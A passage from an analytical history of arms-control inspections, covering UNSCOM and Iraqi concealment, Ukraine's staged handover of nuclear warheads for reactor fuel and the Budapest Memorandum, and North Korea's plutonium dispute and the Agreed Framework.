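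In return, the ban on Iraq's exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had met all its disarmament obligations. Partial compliance brought no relief under this clause. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that disarmament alone should end the sanctions, which made it seem doubtful that even full compliance would lift the ban.

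UNSCOM had far broader powers than ordinary nuclear inspectors. Its teams could arrive anywhere unannounced, stop vehicles, fly their own helicopters and take away documents. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Iraq had to disclose everything and UNSCOM had to check it, so any remaining doubt counted against Iraq.

### False declarations, delays and moving convoys

On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having any biological weapons. By its own later account, it had 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents at the time. UNSCOM's January 1999 report, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), traces the false declaration to a committee of senior officials that had decided to hand over part of the arsenal, mainly the least modern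 weapons, and hide the rest. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, Iraq kept back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

Iraq delayed inspectors who went looking for the rest, and a United Nations chronology lists the incidents by date. In June 1991 Iraqis fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. That September a team refused to give up nuclear documents it had found, and Iraq held the team in a car park for four days. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture, where they expected to find weapons archives, for about three weeks. When they got in, the evidence suggested that somebody had removed things in the meantime. In March 1996 teams waited up to 17 hours to enter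 sites, which is long enough to remove documents, though much shorter than the months it can take to build a weapon.

UNSCOM had the right to inspect without notice, but Iraqi security officers tracked its teams closely enough to predict many visits. Inspectors regularly found files missing, rooms stripped and computers wiped. U-2 photographs taken during stand-offs in June 1996 showed vehicles moving at security compounds next to presidential areas. On 17 September 1997, inspectors waiting to enter a site filmed Iraqis moving files, burning papers and tipping cans of ash into a river.

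Iraq gave way when obstruction seemed likely to have serious consequences. It let the team leave the car park after the Security Council threatened enforcement, and let UNSCOM's aircraft fly again after American, British and French air raids in January 1993. Later the threat weakened. A divided Council had not declared Iraq in "material breach" since 1993, according to a later chronology by The Washington Institute, an American research organisation. On 12 June 1996 the Council demanded immediate access to all sites, and the next day Iraq turned away another team.

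Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, then went to Baghdad and accepted special rules for "sensitive sites". He later told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the war, that the rules caused some delay but guaranteed that inspections took place. Iraq was supposed to stop all movement inside these sites while the inspectors waited. In September 1997, an inspector in an UNSCOM helicopter tried to photograph vehicles moving inside a sensitive site, and an Iraqi officer on board manhandled him.

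### The presidential sites

After winning special treatment for some sites, Iraq claimed that others were completely exempt from inspection. In the autumn of 1997 it barred inspectors from three "presidential sites". In December the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, that eight presidential complexes with more than 1,000 buildings were "absolutely off-limits", Inter Press Service reported. The United States built up a force of more than 25,000 troops in the Gulf.

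Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, signed a memorandum with Aziz in Baghdad on 23 February 1998. The United Nations' *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (1998) contains the text, in which Iraq again promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" and UNSCOM undertook to respect Iraq's concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. At the eight complexes, senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors, in effect as a second neutral intermediary watching the first. The diplomats could only observe and report. Under the procedures in the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (1998), UNSCOM and the IAEA still decided whether and when to go in.

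Twenty diplomats and about 70 inspectors toured the complexes between 26 March and 2 April. The United Nations' *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (1998) reports that Iraqi officials were often ready to break down steel doors when nobody had the key. But they objected to aerial photographs, detailed sketches and satellite positioning equipment. They had some reason to, since a palace's coordinates could also be used to bomb it. Iran later made a similar complaint.

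Charles Duelfer, the American who led the inspectors, wrote that the visits to the presidential sites were not a search and that Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. Most of the buildings were empty. Iraqi officials said they had cleared many of them months earlier for fear of an attack, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. Ends Visits to Presidential Sites in Iraq*. That may well have been true, but they may also have cleared them because inspectors were coming. The visits established that UNSCOM could enter the palaces, but gave almost no evidence about what had been in them.

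### Growth medium and a defector

Even when Iraq emptied a building, it could not erase all evidence of what it had bought abroad. In late 1994 UNSCOM discovered that in 1988 Iraq had imported 39 tons of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria. Iraq's small civilian biotechnology industry could not have used that much.

Iraq had expected questions about its growth medium and had falsified records to answer them. In 1991 it transferred large amounts of the medium to the state medical importer, with forged import papers. The next year it asked health departments to sign false receipts for the part it had already used to make biological agents. In March 1995 it declared that the medium was for medical diagnosis, citing documents it later admitted it had "recreated". In April, UNSCOM told the Security Council that there was a high risk the medium had been used for weapons.

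On 1 July 1995 Iraq first admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. It had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at a plant called Al-Hakam, but it still denied putting either into weapons. Inspectors had known about Al-Hakam since September 1991, when Iraq showed them a fake laboratory and said the plant made single-cell protein, a food product. By 1995 UNSCOM had cameras there too, but they recorded only current activity and could not reveal that Iraq had lied about the plant's past.

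In July 1995 Iraq threatened to end all cooperation on 31 August unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, then fled Baghdad on 7 August and reached Jordan the next day. Iraq dropped its deadline and invited Ekéus back. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq admitted on 17 August that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also disclosed further agents and production sites, and withdrew a "full, final and complete disclosure" submitted 13 days earlier. By Iraq's new figures, Al-Hakam alone had made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990.

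On 20 August Iraqi officials directed Ekéus to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel. A locked shed there held boxes with well over half a million pages of documents, along with films, computer disks and missile parts. The Iraqi government claimed that Kamel had hidden all this from it. But The Independent reported that a gardener had told an inspector that special forces brought the boxes on 10 August. The farm's manager later told UNSCOM that security officers had seized the farm about ten days before the visit. Most of the papers concerned nuclear work, and only about 200 documents dealt with biology.

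The defection also embarrassed UNSCOM. As *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities* recounts, in June 1995 the inspectors had told the Council that the remaining uncertainties about missiles and chemical weapons did not fit a pattern of concealment. By the end of September Iraq had admitted to making its own missile engines and to a much larger programme for the nerve agent VX than it had declared. UNSCOM concluded that its earlier confidence had generally come from taking Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on it demanded documents or physical evidence, which was reasonable, but much of that evidence no longer existed.

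### Weapons destroyed in secret

Kamel's second message attracted much less attention. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records his meeting with Ekéus in Amman on 22 August. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began and that he himself had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons.

UNSCOM reconstructed what had probably happened. In late June 1991, after inspectors had photographed the calutrons, the committee in Baghdad decided to get rid of some of the weapons it had hidden. That summer Iraqis blew up missiles and warheads, melted down parts and buried the remains, without telling the inspectors. Iraq admitted this only in March 1992, when UNSCOM said it had evidence of undeclared weapons. Iraq said it had made no written or visual record because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to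 anybody".

Destroying weapons without inspectors present breached the ceasefire terms, which required supervision. It also removed evidence that Iraq would need later. If inspectors had watched a crew cut up a warhead, they could have crossed it off the list. Instead, they had to work out from a crater full of scrap how many warheads had gone into it.

Iraq then tampered with the scrap. In April 1992 it presented what it said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads, and inspectors counted 43 nosecones. Iraq later admitted planting about 25 of these to conceal its 25 biological warheads. It also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles, though it had destroyed only 83, apparently to hide tests and its attempts to build its own missiles.

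Despite these tricks, UNSCOM accounted for nearly all the imported missiles by drawing up a material balance, which compares everything a country acquired with everything it used or destroyed. Iraq had imported 819. It said it had used 8 before 1980, 516 in its war with Iran, 69 in tests and 93 in the Gulf War. UNSCOM watched the destruction of 48, and Iraq said it had destroyed the other 85 on its own. The foreign supplier gave UNSCOM delivery figures and engine serial numbers, so the total did not depend on Iraq's word. Inspectors dug up the scrap and identified engines from 83 of the 85. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members were satisfied that they had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819.

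They couldn't do this for anthrax, because Iraq had made it domestically and provided records for only one year. Experts had to estimate output from the capacity of the equipment and the supply of growth medium, and thought Iraq could easily have made far more than it declared. Iraq had declared five anthrax warheads, but laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven. In July 1998 Iraq replied that it had filled 16 warheads with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin, the reverse of its earlier figures. It offered no supporting documents, and by then its accounts were so distrusted that even a true correction would have looked false.

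Some of the missing chemical weapons may still have been usable. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent after the Gulf War, and that the agent would have decayed by then. Inspectors recovered a dozen similar shells and found that the mustard was still 94% to 97% pure after seven years. In July 1998 an inspection team at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. An Iraqi official took the document from the chief inspector, and Iraq refused to return it.

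The next month Iraq insisted that UNSCOM must either show that banned weapons remained or declare the job finished. UNSCOM replied that this would reverse the burden of proof even though Iraq controlled the most basic information. UNSCOM was right that Iraq's rule would favour whichever inspected country hid things best. But under the existing rule Iraq had to provide proof, and if it was now telling the truth, it had destroyed that proof in 1991.

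### American intelligence inside UNSCOM

A monitor that cannot trust the host's information needs other sources. UNSCOM acknowledged that it could not have made the progress it did without information from outside Iraq. Governments also supplied most of its staff and paid their salaries. This kept UNSCOM's budget to about $35 million a year, but it gave those that could contribute the most a large role in its work.

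After 1995 the inspectors concluded that the forces guarding Saddam, the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, were also hiding the weapons. Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former American marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence service to provide radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks, Time reported. The United States later installed its own listening equipment. It gave Butler and his deputy, Duelfer, the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to the Arms Control Association. American officials blamed Iraq for this because it used the same people to guard the weapons and the president. Ritter made the same point about the guards, though he had resigned and become a critic of American policy.

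Washington confirmed that operation in January 1999. In March, Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* described a second one, which the United States had concealed from Ekéus and Butler. By his account, American technicians hid antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and used them to listen to the Iraqi military. A host fears hidden devices like these in any instrument a rival supplies. An American official told Gellman that Washington had not wanted to depend on a multinational body for its access. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, in *Arms Control Today*, noted that the information sought was unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate.

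The evidence for the second operation is weaker, since it comes from unnamed officials and documents. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had kept information from UNSCOM. Annan, Ekéus and Butler denied knowing of the operation and expressed concern. Butler had responded more fiercely to the January reports, saying "Are we spies? Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). He may have been right about his own intentions, but he could not rule out an operation that the Americans had hidden from him.

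Iraq had been complaining about the American role in UNSCOM for some time. In October 1997 it demanded that all Americans working for UNSCOM leave and that UNSCOM stop giving cover to the U-2 "spy plane". It expelled the Americans in November, and most of the other inspectors withdrew too, until Russia arranged their return. According to the Acronym Institute, Aziz said on television in April 1998 that UNSCOM was "Anglo-American in its basis". Iraq used the complaint to keep inspectors away from things it was hiding, but it was partly true.

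An intermediary in this position loses much of its value. The host now has an innocent reason to refuse entry, so each refusal is weaker evidence of cheating. Governments that distrust the main supplier of intelligence can dismiss the inspectors' findings as that supplier's own. But if UNSCOM had refused American help, it would have been much less likely to detect false statements in Iraq's declarations.

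The dispute led to the end of UNSCOM. After Butler reported in December 1998 that Iraq was obstructing inspections, he withdrew his staff ahead of American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, and Blix wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors.

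### The missing weapons in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned in November 2002, after almost four years away, while the United States prepared for war. Iraq gave UNMOVIC the air force document it had seized from inspectors in 1998. On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the document left about 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February he warned against assuming that they existed, though he could not rule it out.

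Others treated such figures as signs of a stockpile. On 5 February the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but could have made 25,000. He also said that, by a conservative estimate, Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. The previous August Vice President Dick Cheney had cited Kamel's testimony as evidence that Iraq had resumed pursuing nuclear weapons. Kamel had told the UN that the programmes had stopped. He could not correct Cheney, because Saddam's men had killed him after he returned to Iraq in 1996.

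The missing bombs were weak evidence of a stockpile. Iraq's accounts would not have balanced in 2003 whether it had kept some of the weapons or had destroyed them all in 1991 without keeping records. Since the discrepancy was about equally likely in both cases, it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether Iraq still had weapons. Iraq's long record of lying was a better reason for suspicion, but it was evidence of dishonesty more than of hidden weapons.

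New inspections could distinguish between the two possibilities. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and reported no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. It did find some empty chemical warheads, and it judged that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision. Iraq also dug up the site where it said it had destroyed its 157 biological bombs, and UNMOVIC could account for 128 of them. On 7 March Blix said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

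The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. It attributed this restraint to Saddam's wish to end sanctions, and thought he had intended to resume production once they ended. According to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, Duelfer, who by then led the group, told the Senate in October 2004 that the biological stockpiles had also been eliminated after the 1991 war. These findings broadly confirmed Kamel's second message.

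Fear of Iran may explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had so little left to hide. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. If so, Iraq was one of the hosts that refuse entry even though they don't have the weapons.

Inspections achieved more than their reputation in 2003 suggested. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and the Al-Hakam plant. Inspections probably also contributed to the secret destruction, since Iraq seems to have acted because inspectors were getting close. But the supervised destruction covered only weapons that had been declared or found, and inspectors never established that there were no others. Between 2004 and 2011, American and Iraqi troops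 came across roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions, all made before 1991 and many corroded.

Even after the 2003 invasion removed Iraq's government, investigators could not establish exactly what had happened in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group could enter any building and question captured officials, but its account of how Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological agents relied heavily on one scientist, Mahmud Firaj Bilal, who had supervised the destruction of the undeclared chemical munitions. The group thought his story reasonably coherent, and other sources supported parts of it, but the group could not verify it physically.

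## Ukraine and North Korea: disarmament exchanged for deliveries in stages

Iraq earned nothing by giving up half its weapons, but Ukraine and North Korea made bargains in 1994 that paid them in instalments.

Suppose a host values its weapons at 40, and another country offers fuel and other aid worth 100 to the host in exchange for them. If all the aid arrives first, the host can keep the weapons too and end up 40 better off than if it had kept its word. If the host gives up the weapons first, the other country can withhold the aid.

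If they split the exchange into ten equal steps, the host receives aid worth 10 in each step and then hands over weapons worth 4, a net gain of 6. A host that stops after the first delivery keeps weapons worth 4 but loses the net gain of 54 from the remaining nine steps. Stopping after the fifth delivery would lose it 30, and stopping after the ninth would still lose it 6. The supplier also risks less, because it is never more than one delivery ahead.

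After the tenth delivery nothing more is coming, so the host does better to keep the last of its weapons. A supplier that expects this won't send the tenth delivery. That makes the ninth the last, and the same reasoning then applies to the ninth, and so on back to the start. Something outside the series has to secure the final step, such as a deposit with a third party or a friendship that the host would lose by cheating. Let c be the cost to the host of each step, v the value of each delivery, n the number of steps and B the value of whatever the host gets only if it finishes. After delivery number k, the host continues if

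c < (n − k)(v − c) + B.

At the last step this reduces to c < B. In the example, B has to exceed 4, whereas without stages it would have to exceed 40.

Real exchanges are rarely so easy to divide into stages. A reactor that is 90% built generates no electricity, and a host that has only paused its weapons work still has everything it needs to resume.

### Warheads for reactor fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Ukraine had on its territory about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the kind carried by long-range missiles and bombers. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, notes that Britain, France and China together had considerably fewer. Ukraine had also inherited some 2,500 shorter-range warheads, but all of these had gone to Russia by mid-1992, and Ukraine was still demanding payment for them.

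The remaining warheads had limited military value for Ukraine. Ukrainian troops guarded them, but Ukraine did not have the codes to launch the missiles, and many of the weapons were near the end of their service life. The highly enriched uranium inside them had commercial value, however, because a fuel plant could dilute it for use in power reactors. Ukraine wanted compensation for the uranium, money to dismantle the missile silos, and promises about its security.

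Russia and Ukraine tried to settle this by themselves at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993. The deal collapsed within weeks, and each government accused the other of changing the terms after signature. *Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995), a chronology in *The Nonproliferation Review*, records that on 5 October Ukrainian customs officers stopped two warheads bound for Russia at a railway station near Kyiv because the export forms did not mention compensation. The warheads stayed there until 22 October, while Russian officials worried that they might leak radiation.

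The United States then joined the negotiations, and on 14 January 1994 Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. (This is separate from the Trilateral Initiative on measuring warheads.) The annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) set the terms of the first exchange. Within ten months, Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. This was about half a ton of fuel per warhead. Ukraine would also remove the warheads from all its SS-24s, its most modern missiles. The remaining warheads and fuel would then move over the same period.

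Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to prepare the first fuel shipments, so the United States advanced it $60 million. The United States was already buying uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and would deduct the advance from its payments.

The public text gave no final date. Ukraine was willing to finish by 1 June 1996 but did not want its parliament to know. Russia was willing to write off some of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the shorter-range warheads but did not want other former Soviet republics to ask for the same. The three presidents put both promises in private letters. In February, Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on monthly schedules for the warheads and the fuel, and on a debt write-off of between $400 million and $520 million.

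Ukraine also obtained the right to watch the dismantlement, because it wanted to be sure that Russia would not put the weapons back into service. Once a warhead crossed the border, Russia became the host and Ukraine the monitor. The Russian military regarded the visits as nearly unprecedented. Pifer writes that its experts did not want to discuss dismantlement in front of Americans, so Russia and Ukraine settled the arrangement between themselves. It probably helped that many Ukrainian officers had served in the Soviet missile forces and already knew the weapons.

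Watching a crew take a warhead apart does not prove that nobody will build another. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, points out that a country that still has the fissile material can easily assemble new warheads. Russia had thousands of other warheads in any case. The visits protected Ukraine against the narrower danger that its own weapons would return to service while it was still waiting for payment.

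The first 60 warheads left in March 1994. Ukraine complained that Russia was slow to deliver the fuel, which began to arrive in April. The chronology lists six shipments of warheads by early October. If each was as large as the first three, Ukraine had sent about 360, well over the 200 it owed by mid-November. The exchange continued despite disputes over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and unpaid gas bills. Kazakhstan had a similar bargain with less settled terms, and by February 1994 it had stopped sending missiles to Russia because the two could not agree on payment.

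In May 1996 a dispute over the debt write-off threatened to delay the last trains carrying warheads out of Ukraine. A host has the least left to gain from continuing at this final stage, and Ukraine was using the last thing it could withhold. The two governments settled the dispute, and the final two trains left on 31 May. The next day, Clinton announced in *Statement on Arms Reduction Agreements With Russia and Ukraine* (1996) that none of the more than 4,000 warheads in Ukraine in 1991 remained there.

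Ukraine had good reasons to complete the last step. The United States had promised at least $175 million for dismantling, and much of that work remained. The last SS-24 silo was not destroyed until October 2001. Ukraine was also becoming one of the largest recipients of American aid and hoped for closer ties with NATO. Keeping 50 warheads it could not launch would have put all this at risk.

### A promise that could not come in instalments

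In return, Ukraine also received promises about its security. In Budapest on 5 December 1994, it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek immediate action by the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

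Ukraine could receive fuel in monthly deliveries, but it could not receive safety from invasion that way. Russia could keep its promise not to invade for years and then suddenly break it, when Ukraine would have no warheads left to withhold. Russia had not deposited anything with a third party that it would forfeit if it broke the promise. It breached the memorandum when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

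The duties of the other two signatories have been disputed for longer. American officials always spoke of "assurances" and avoided "guarantees", the word they used for the commitment to defend NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian have a single word for both. Before the Trilateral Statement was signed, the American delegation therefore stated for the negotiating record that this word meant "assurance" wherever it appeared, and the other delegations confirmed this. Both the Bush and Clinton administrations had ruled out a binding treaty, which the Senate would have had to approve.

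Ukraine had asked for more. It published the memorandum in its collection of international treaties, and its politicians have often called it a guarantee. The Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum* uses the same word in its introduction. But the limits were public from the start. The day after the Trilateral Statement, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the statement did not oblige the United States or Russia to intervene if someone attacked Ukraine. The better reading is that the United States and Britain promised to leave Ukraine alone, to consult, and to go to the Security Council over a nuclear threat, but not to fight for Ukraine. Ukrainians can still fairly complain that the great powers encouraged them to rely on a document that offered so little.

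Russia's justification is weaker. In 2014 President Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state with which Russia had signed nothing. Sergei Lavrov, his foreign minister, later said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the text also covers borders and the use of force of any kind. Russia did not attend when the United States, Britain and Ukraine held consultations in Paris in March 2014.

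In February 1994 several members of Ukraine's parliament wanted to disarm slowly, keeping some warheads as security for the promises made to Ukraine. The chronology casts doubt on whether this would have deterred a country that controlled the weapons' launch codes. Ukraine might have gained control in time, though at great expense and against the wishes of both Washington and Moscow. Its warheads were useful for bargaining over fuel, debt and aid, but much less useful for enforcing a promise with no end date.

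### Plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea's bargain began with a failed inspection. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May North Korea declared its nuclear material. It said it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The IAEA carried out six inspections between May 1992 and February 1993.

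The inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, where North Korea separated plutonium from spent fuel, and sent the swabs to laboratories. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was last separated. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays within one year of separation, and about 14% within three. A single operation in 1990 should have left plutonium of a single age, but the swabs indicated operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

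The waste was also evidence against the declaration. When a plant separates plutonium, the leftover liquid carries traces with the same isotopic make-up as the product. The Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes a mismatch between the plutonium and waste that North Korea had declared and the results of the IAEA's analysis. The most likely explanation was that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The samples could not show whether this was a few grams or several kilograms, but American intelligence agencies thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

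The IAEA asked to visit two sites that seemed to store the missing waste, which might have settled the matter. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had no nuclear purpose. In February 1993 the agency invoked its right to a special inspection, and American officials showed its board satellite photographs that suggested an attempt to disguise one of the sites. The board demanded access on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in June it suspended the withdrawal, a day before it was due to take effect.

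This refusal followed laboratory results that the host could not explain, so it is much stronger evidence of concealment than a refusal alone.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA wanted to set aside selected rods and record where in the core they had been. Fuel changes as it burns, so measurements would have shown whether these were the original rods from 1986 or replacements for a load that North Korea had secretly removed. North Korea unloaded the rods too fast and mixed them up, which made this check impossible. The rods also contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon, but in June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and persuaded Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, to negotiate.

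### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium. In return it would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was ready. The United States set up a consortium with South Korea and Japan, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to supply the reactors and the oil.

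| When | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | Freeze the small reactor, two larger ones under construction, and the fuel and reprocessing plants, with the IAEA watching | Begin oil deliveries and ease trade restrictions |
| By October 1995 | Maintain the freeze | Deliver 150,000 tons of oil |
| Every year after that, until the first new reactor is complete | Maintain the freeze and store the spent fuel | Deliver 500,000 tons of oil and build the reactors |
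| After much of the project is built, before key nuclear parts arrive | Accept full inspection, including of its plutonium history | Then deliver the nuclear parts |
| By completion of the first reactor | Let all the spent fuel leave the country | Complete the first reactor |
| By completion of the second | Finish dismantling the frozen plants | Complete the second reactor |

The American government insisted that the deal did not depend on trust. In a fact sheet reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), the government pointed out that North Korea would receive no significant nuclear parts until it had resolved the questions about its nuclear past. North Korea also had reason for doubt, because Congress had not approved the deal. In his *Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the oil.

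Only the smaller part of the exchange with North Korea came in regular instalments. For each year that North Korea produced no plutonium, it received a year's oil, a fair match that either side could end with little loss. The larger part was the reactors, which would cost about $4.6 billion. In return, North Korea was to accept full inspection, let its spent fuel be removed and dismantle its plants. All of this was to come years later. Until then the 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in a pond at Yongbyon, so North Korea could gain about as much by abandoning the agreement in 2002 as in 1994. Ukraine, by contrast, had fewer warheads left to keep after each trainload it sent to Russia.

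Postponing the inspections made it possible to stop plutonium production at once, without first requiring North Korea to admit that it had lied. Uncertainty about whether it already had a bomb was also one of North Korea's best bargaining chips, and it would not have given that up for a first shipment of oil. But the delay left the IAEA monitoring only the buildings that North Korea had declared, although the agency did not believe the declaration.

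### Late oil, a new accusation and broken seals

The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon throughout the freeze, and American technicians helped seal the spent rods in cans. But North Korea would not let the agency measure the waste in the reprocessing plant, and the two sides never agreed on how to preserve the operating records that a later inspection would need. The IAEA could keep continuous track of the rods in the pond, but not of whatever plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992.

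In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The framework gave no one the right to inspect the site. After months of talks, in which the United States pledged more food aid, American inspectors entered in May 1999 and found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor. North Korea had thus let a rival into a sensitive site in return for aid. The visit also showed how easily outsiders could misjudge an underground site.

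The target date for the reactors was 2003, but KEDO poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Oil often arrived late because Congress was slow to fund it and prices rose. The Congressional Research Service (2001) put the estimated cost of the oil at $100 million to $120 million for 2001, and reported that the Clinton administration had considered replacing one of the reactors with a conventional power station.

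The delays led to a dispute over when full inspection should begin. The IAEA expected to need three or four years to check North Korea's past nuclear activities. The Bush administration argued that inspectors should start early enough to finish before the nuclear parts were ready. North Korea replied that it had no obligation until a significant part of the project existed. The agreement gave each side some support, because it set the start of the obligation at that point but required the checks to be finished before the parts arrived. If neither side gave way, a further delay of several years was unavoidable.

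In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. American officials said the North Koreans had admitted it. North Korea later denied this and said it had only claimed the right to have nuclear weapons. In November KEDO's board decided to stop the oil deliveries, starting in December.

North Korea then undid the freeze within weeks. On 12 December it said it would restart its reactor. From 21 December its workers cut the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras, first at the reactor, then at the spent fuel pond and the reprocessing plant. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) reported this to governments and added that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration. The inspectors left on 31 December, and on 10 January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal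 from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The seals and cameras had worked, since the breach was detected and made public, but North Korea still reprocessed the 8,000 rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### Who broke the Agreed Framework

By the American account, North Korea secretly broke the agreement first, in the late 1990s. It bought centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen. The framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment.

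North Korea said the United States had failed to keep its word for years. The reactors were late, most economic sanctions remained until 2000, and the two countries never opened the liaison offices they had promised. The United States had also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Yet in January 2002 President Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil", and a leaked review of American nuclear policy listed it as a possible target.

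The American accusation was right in substance. North Korea later displayed a large enrichment plant, which it could hardly have built without years of earlier work. But in 2002 American officials had thought such a plant might be running by the middle of the decade, and by 2007 they expressed less confidence about how far the programme had got. North Korea's complaints were also largely true, although 2003 was a target, not a binding deadline. The secret purchases were the more serious breach, because the United States could not respond to purchases it did not know about, while North Korea could count the oil deliveries.

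Stopping the oil may still have been a mistake. A uranium bomb was probably years away, whereas the plutonium in the pond could have been made into a bomb within months. With the oil gone and the reactors in doubt, North Korea had little to gain by keeping the freeze. Defenders of the decision answer that sending oil to a country that was cheating would have encouraged more cheating. That is a reasonable argument, but they had no other way to keep the seals in place.

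### "Action for action"

China brought the United States, North and South Korea, Japan and Russia together in the Six-Party Talks from 2003. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the six agreed to proceed on the principle of "action for action". That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks and carried out its first nuclear test before returning.

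In February 2007, the six parties agreed on smaller steps. North Korea would first shut down Yongbyon and readmit the IAEA in exchange for 50,000 tons of oil. It would then disable the plants and declare all its nuclear programmes in exchange for energy aid equivalent to another 950,000 tons. The first step was delayed until the $25 million was returned in June. According to the IAEA (2007), an agency team visited from 26 to 29 June, and the agency's board approved a special monitoring arrangement on 9 July. IAEA inspectors confirmed the shutdown that month.

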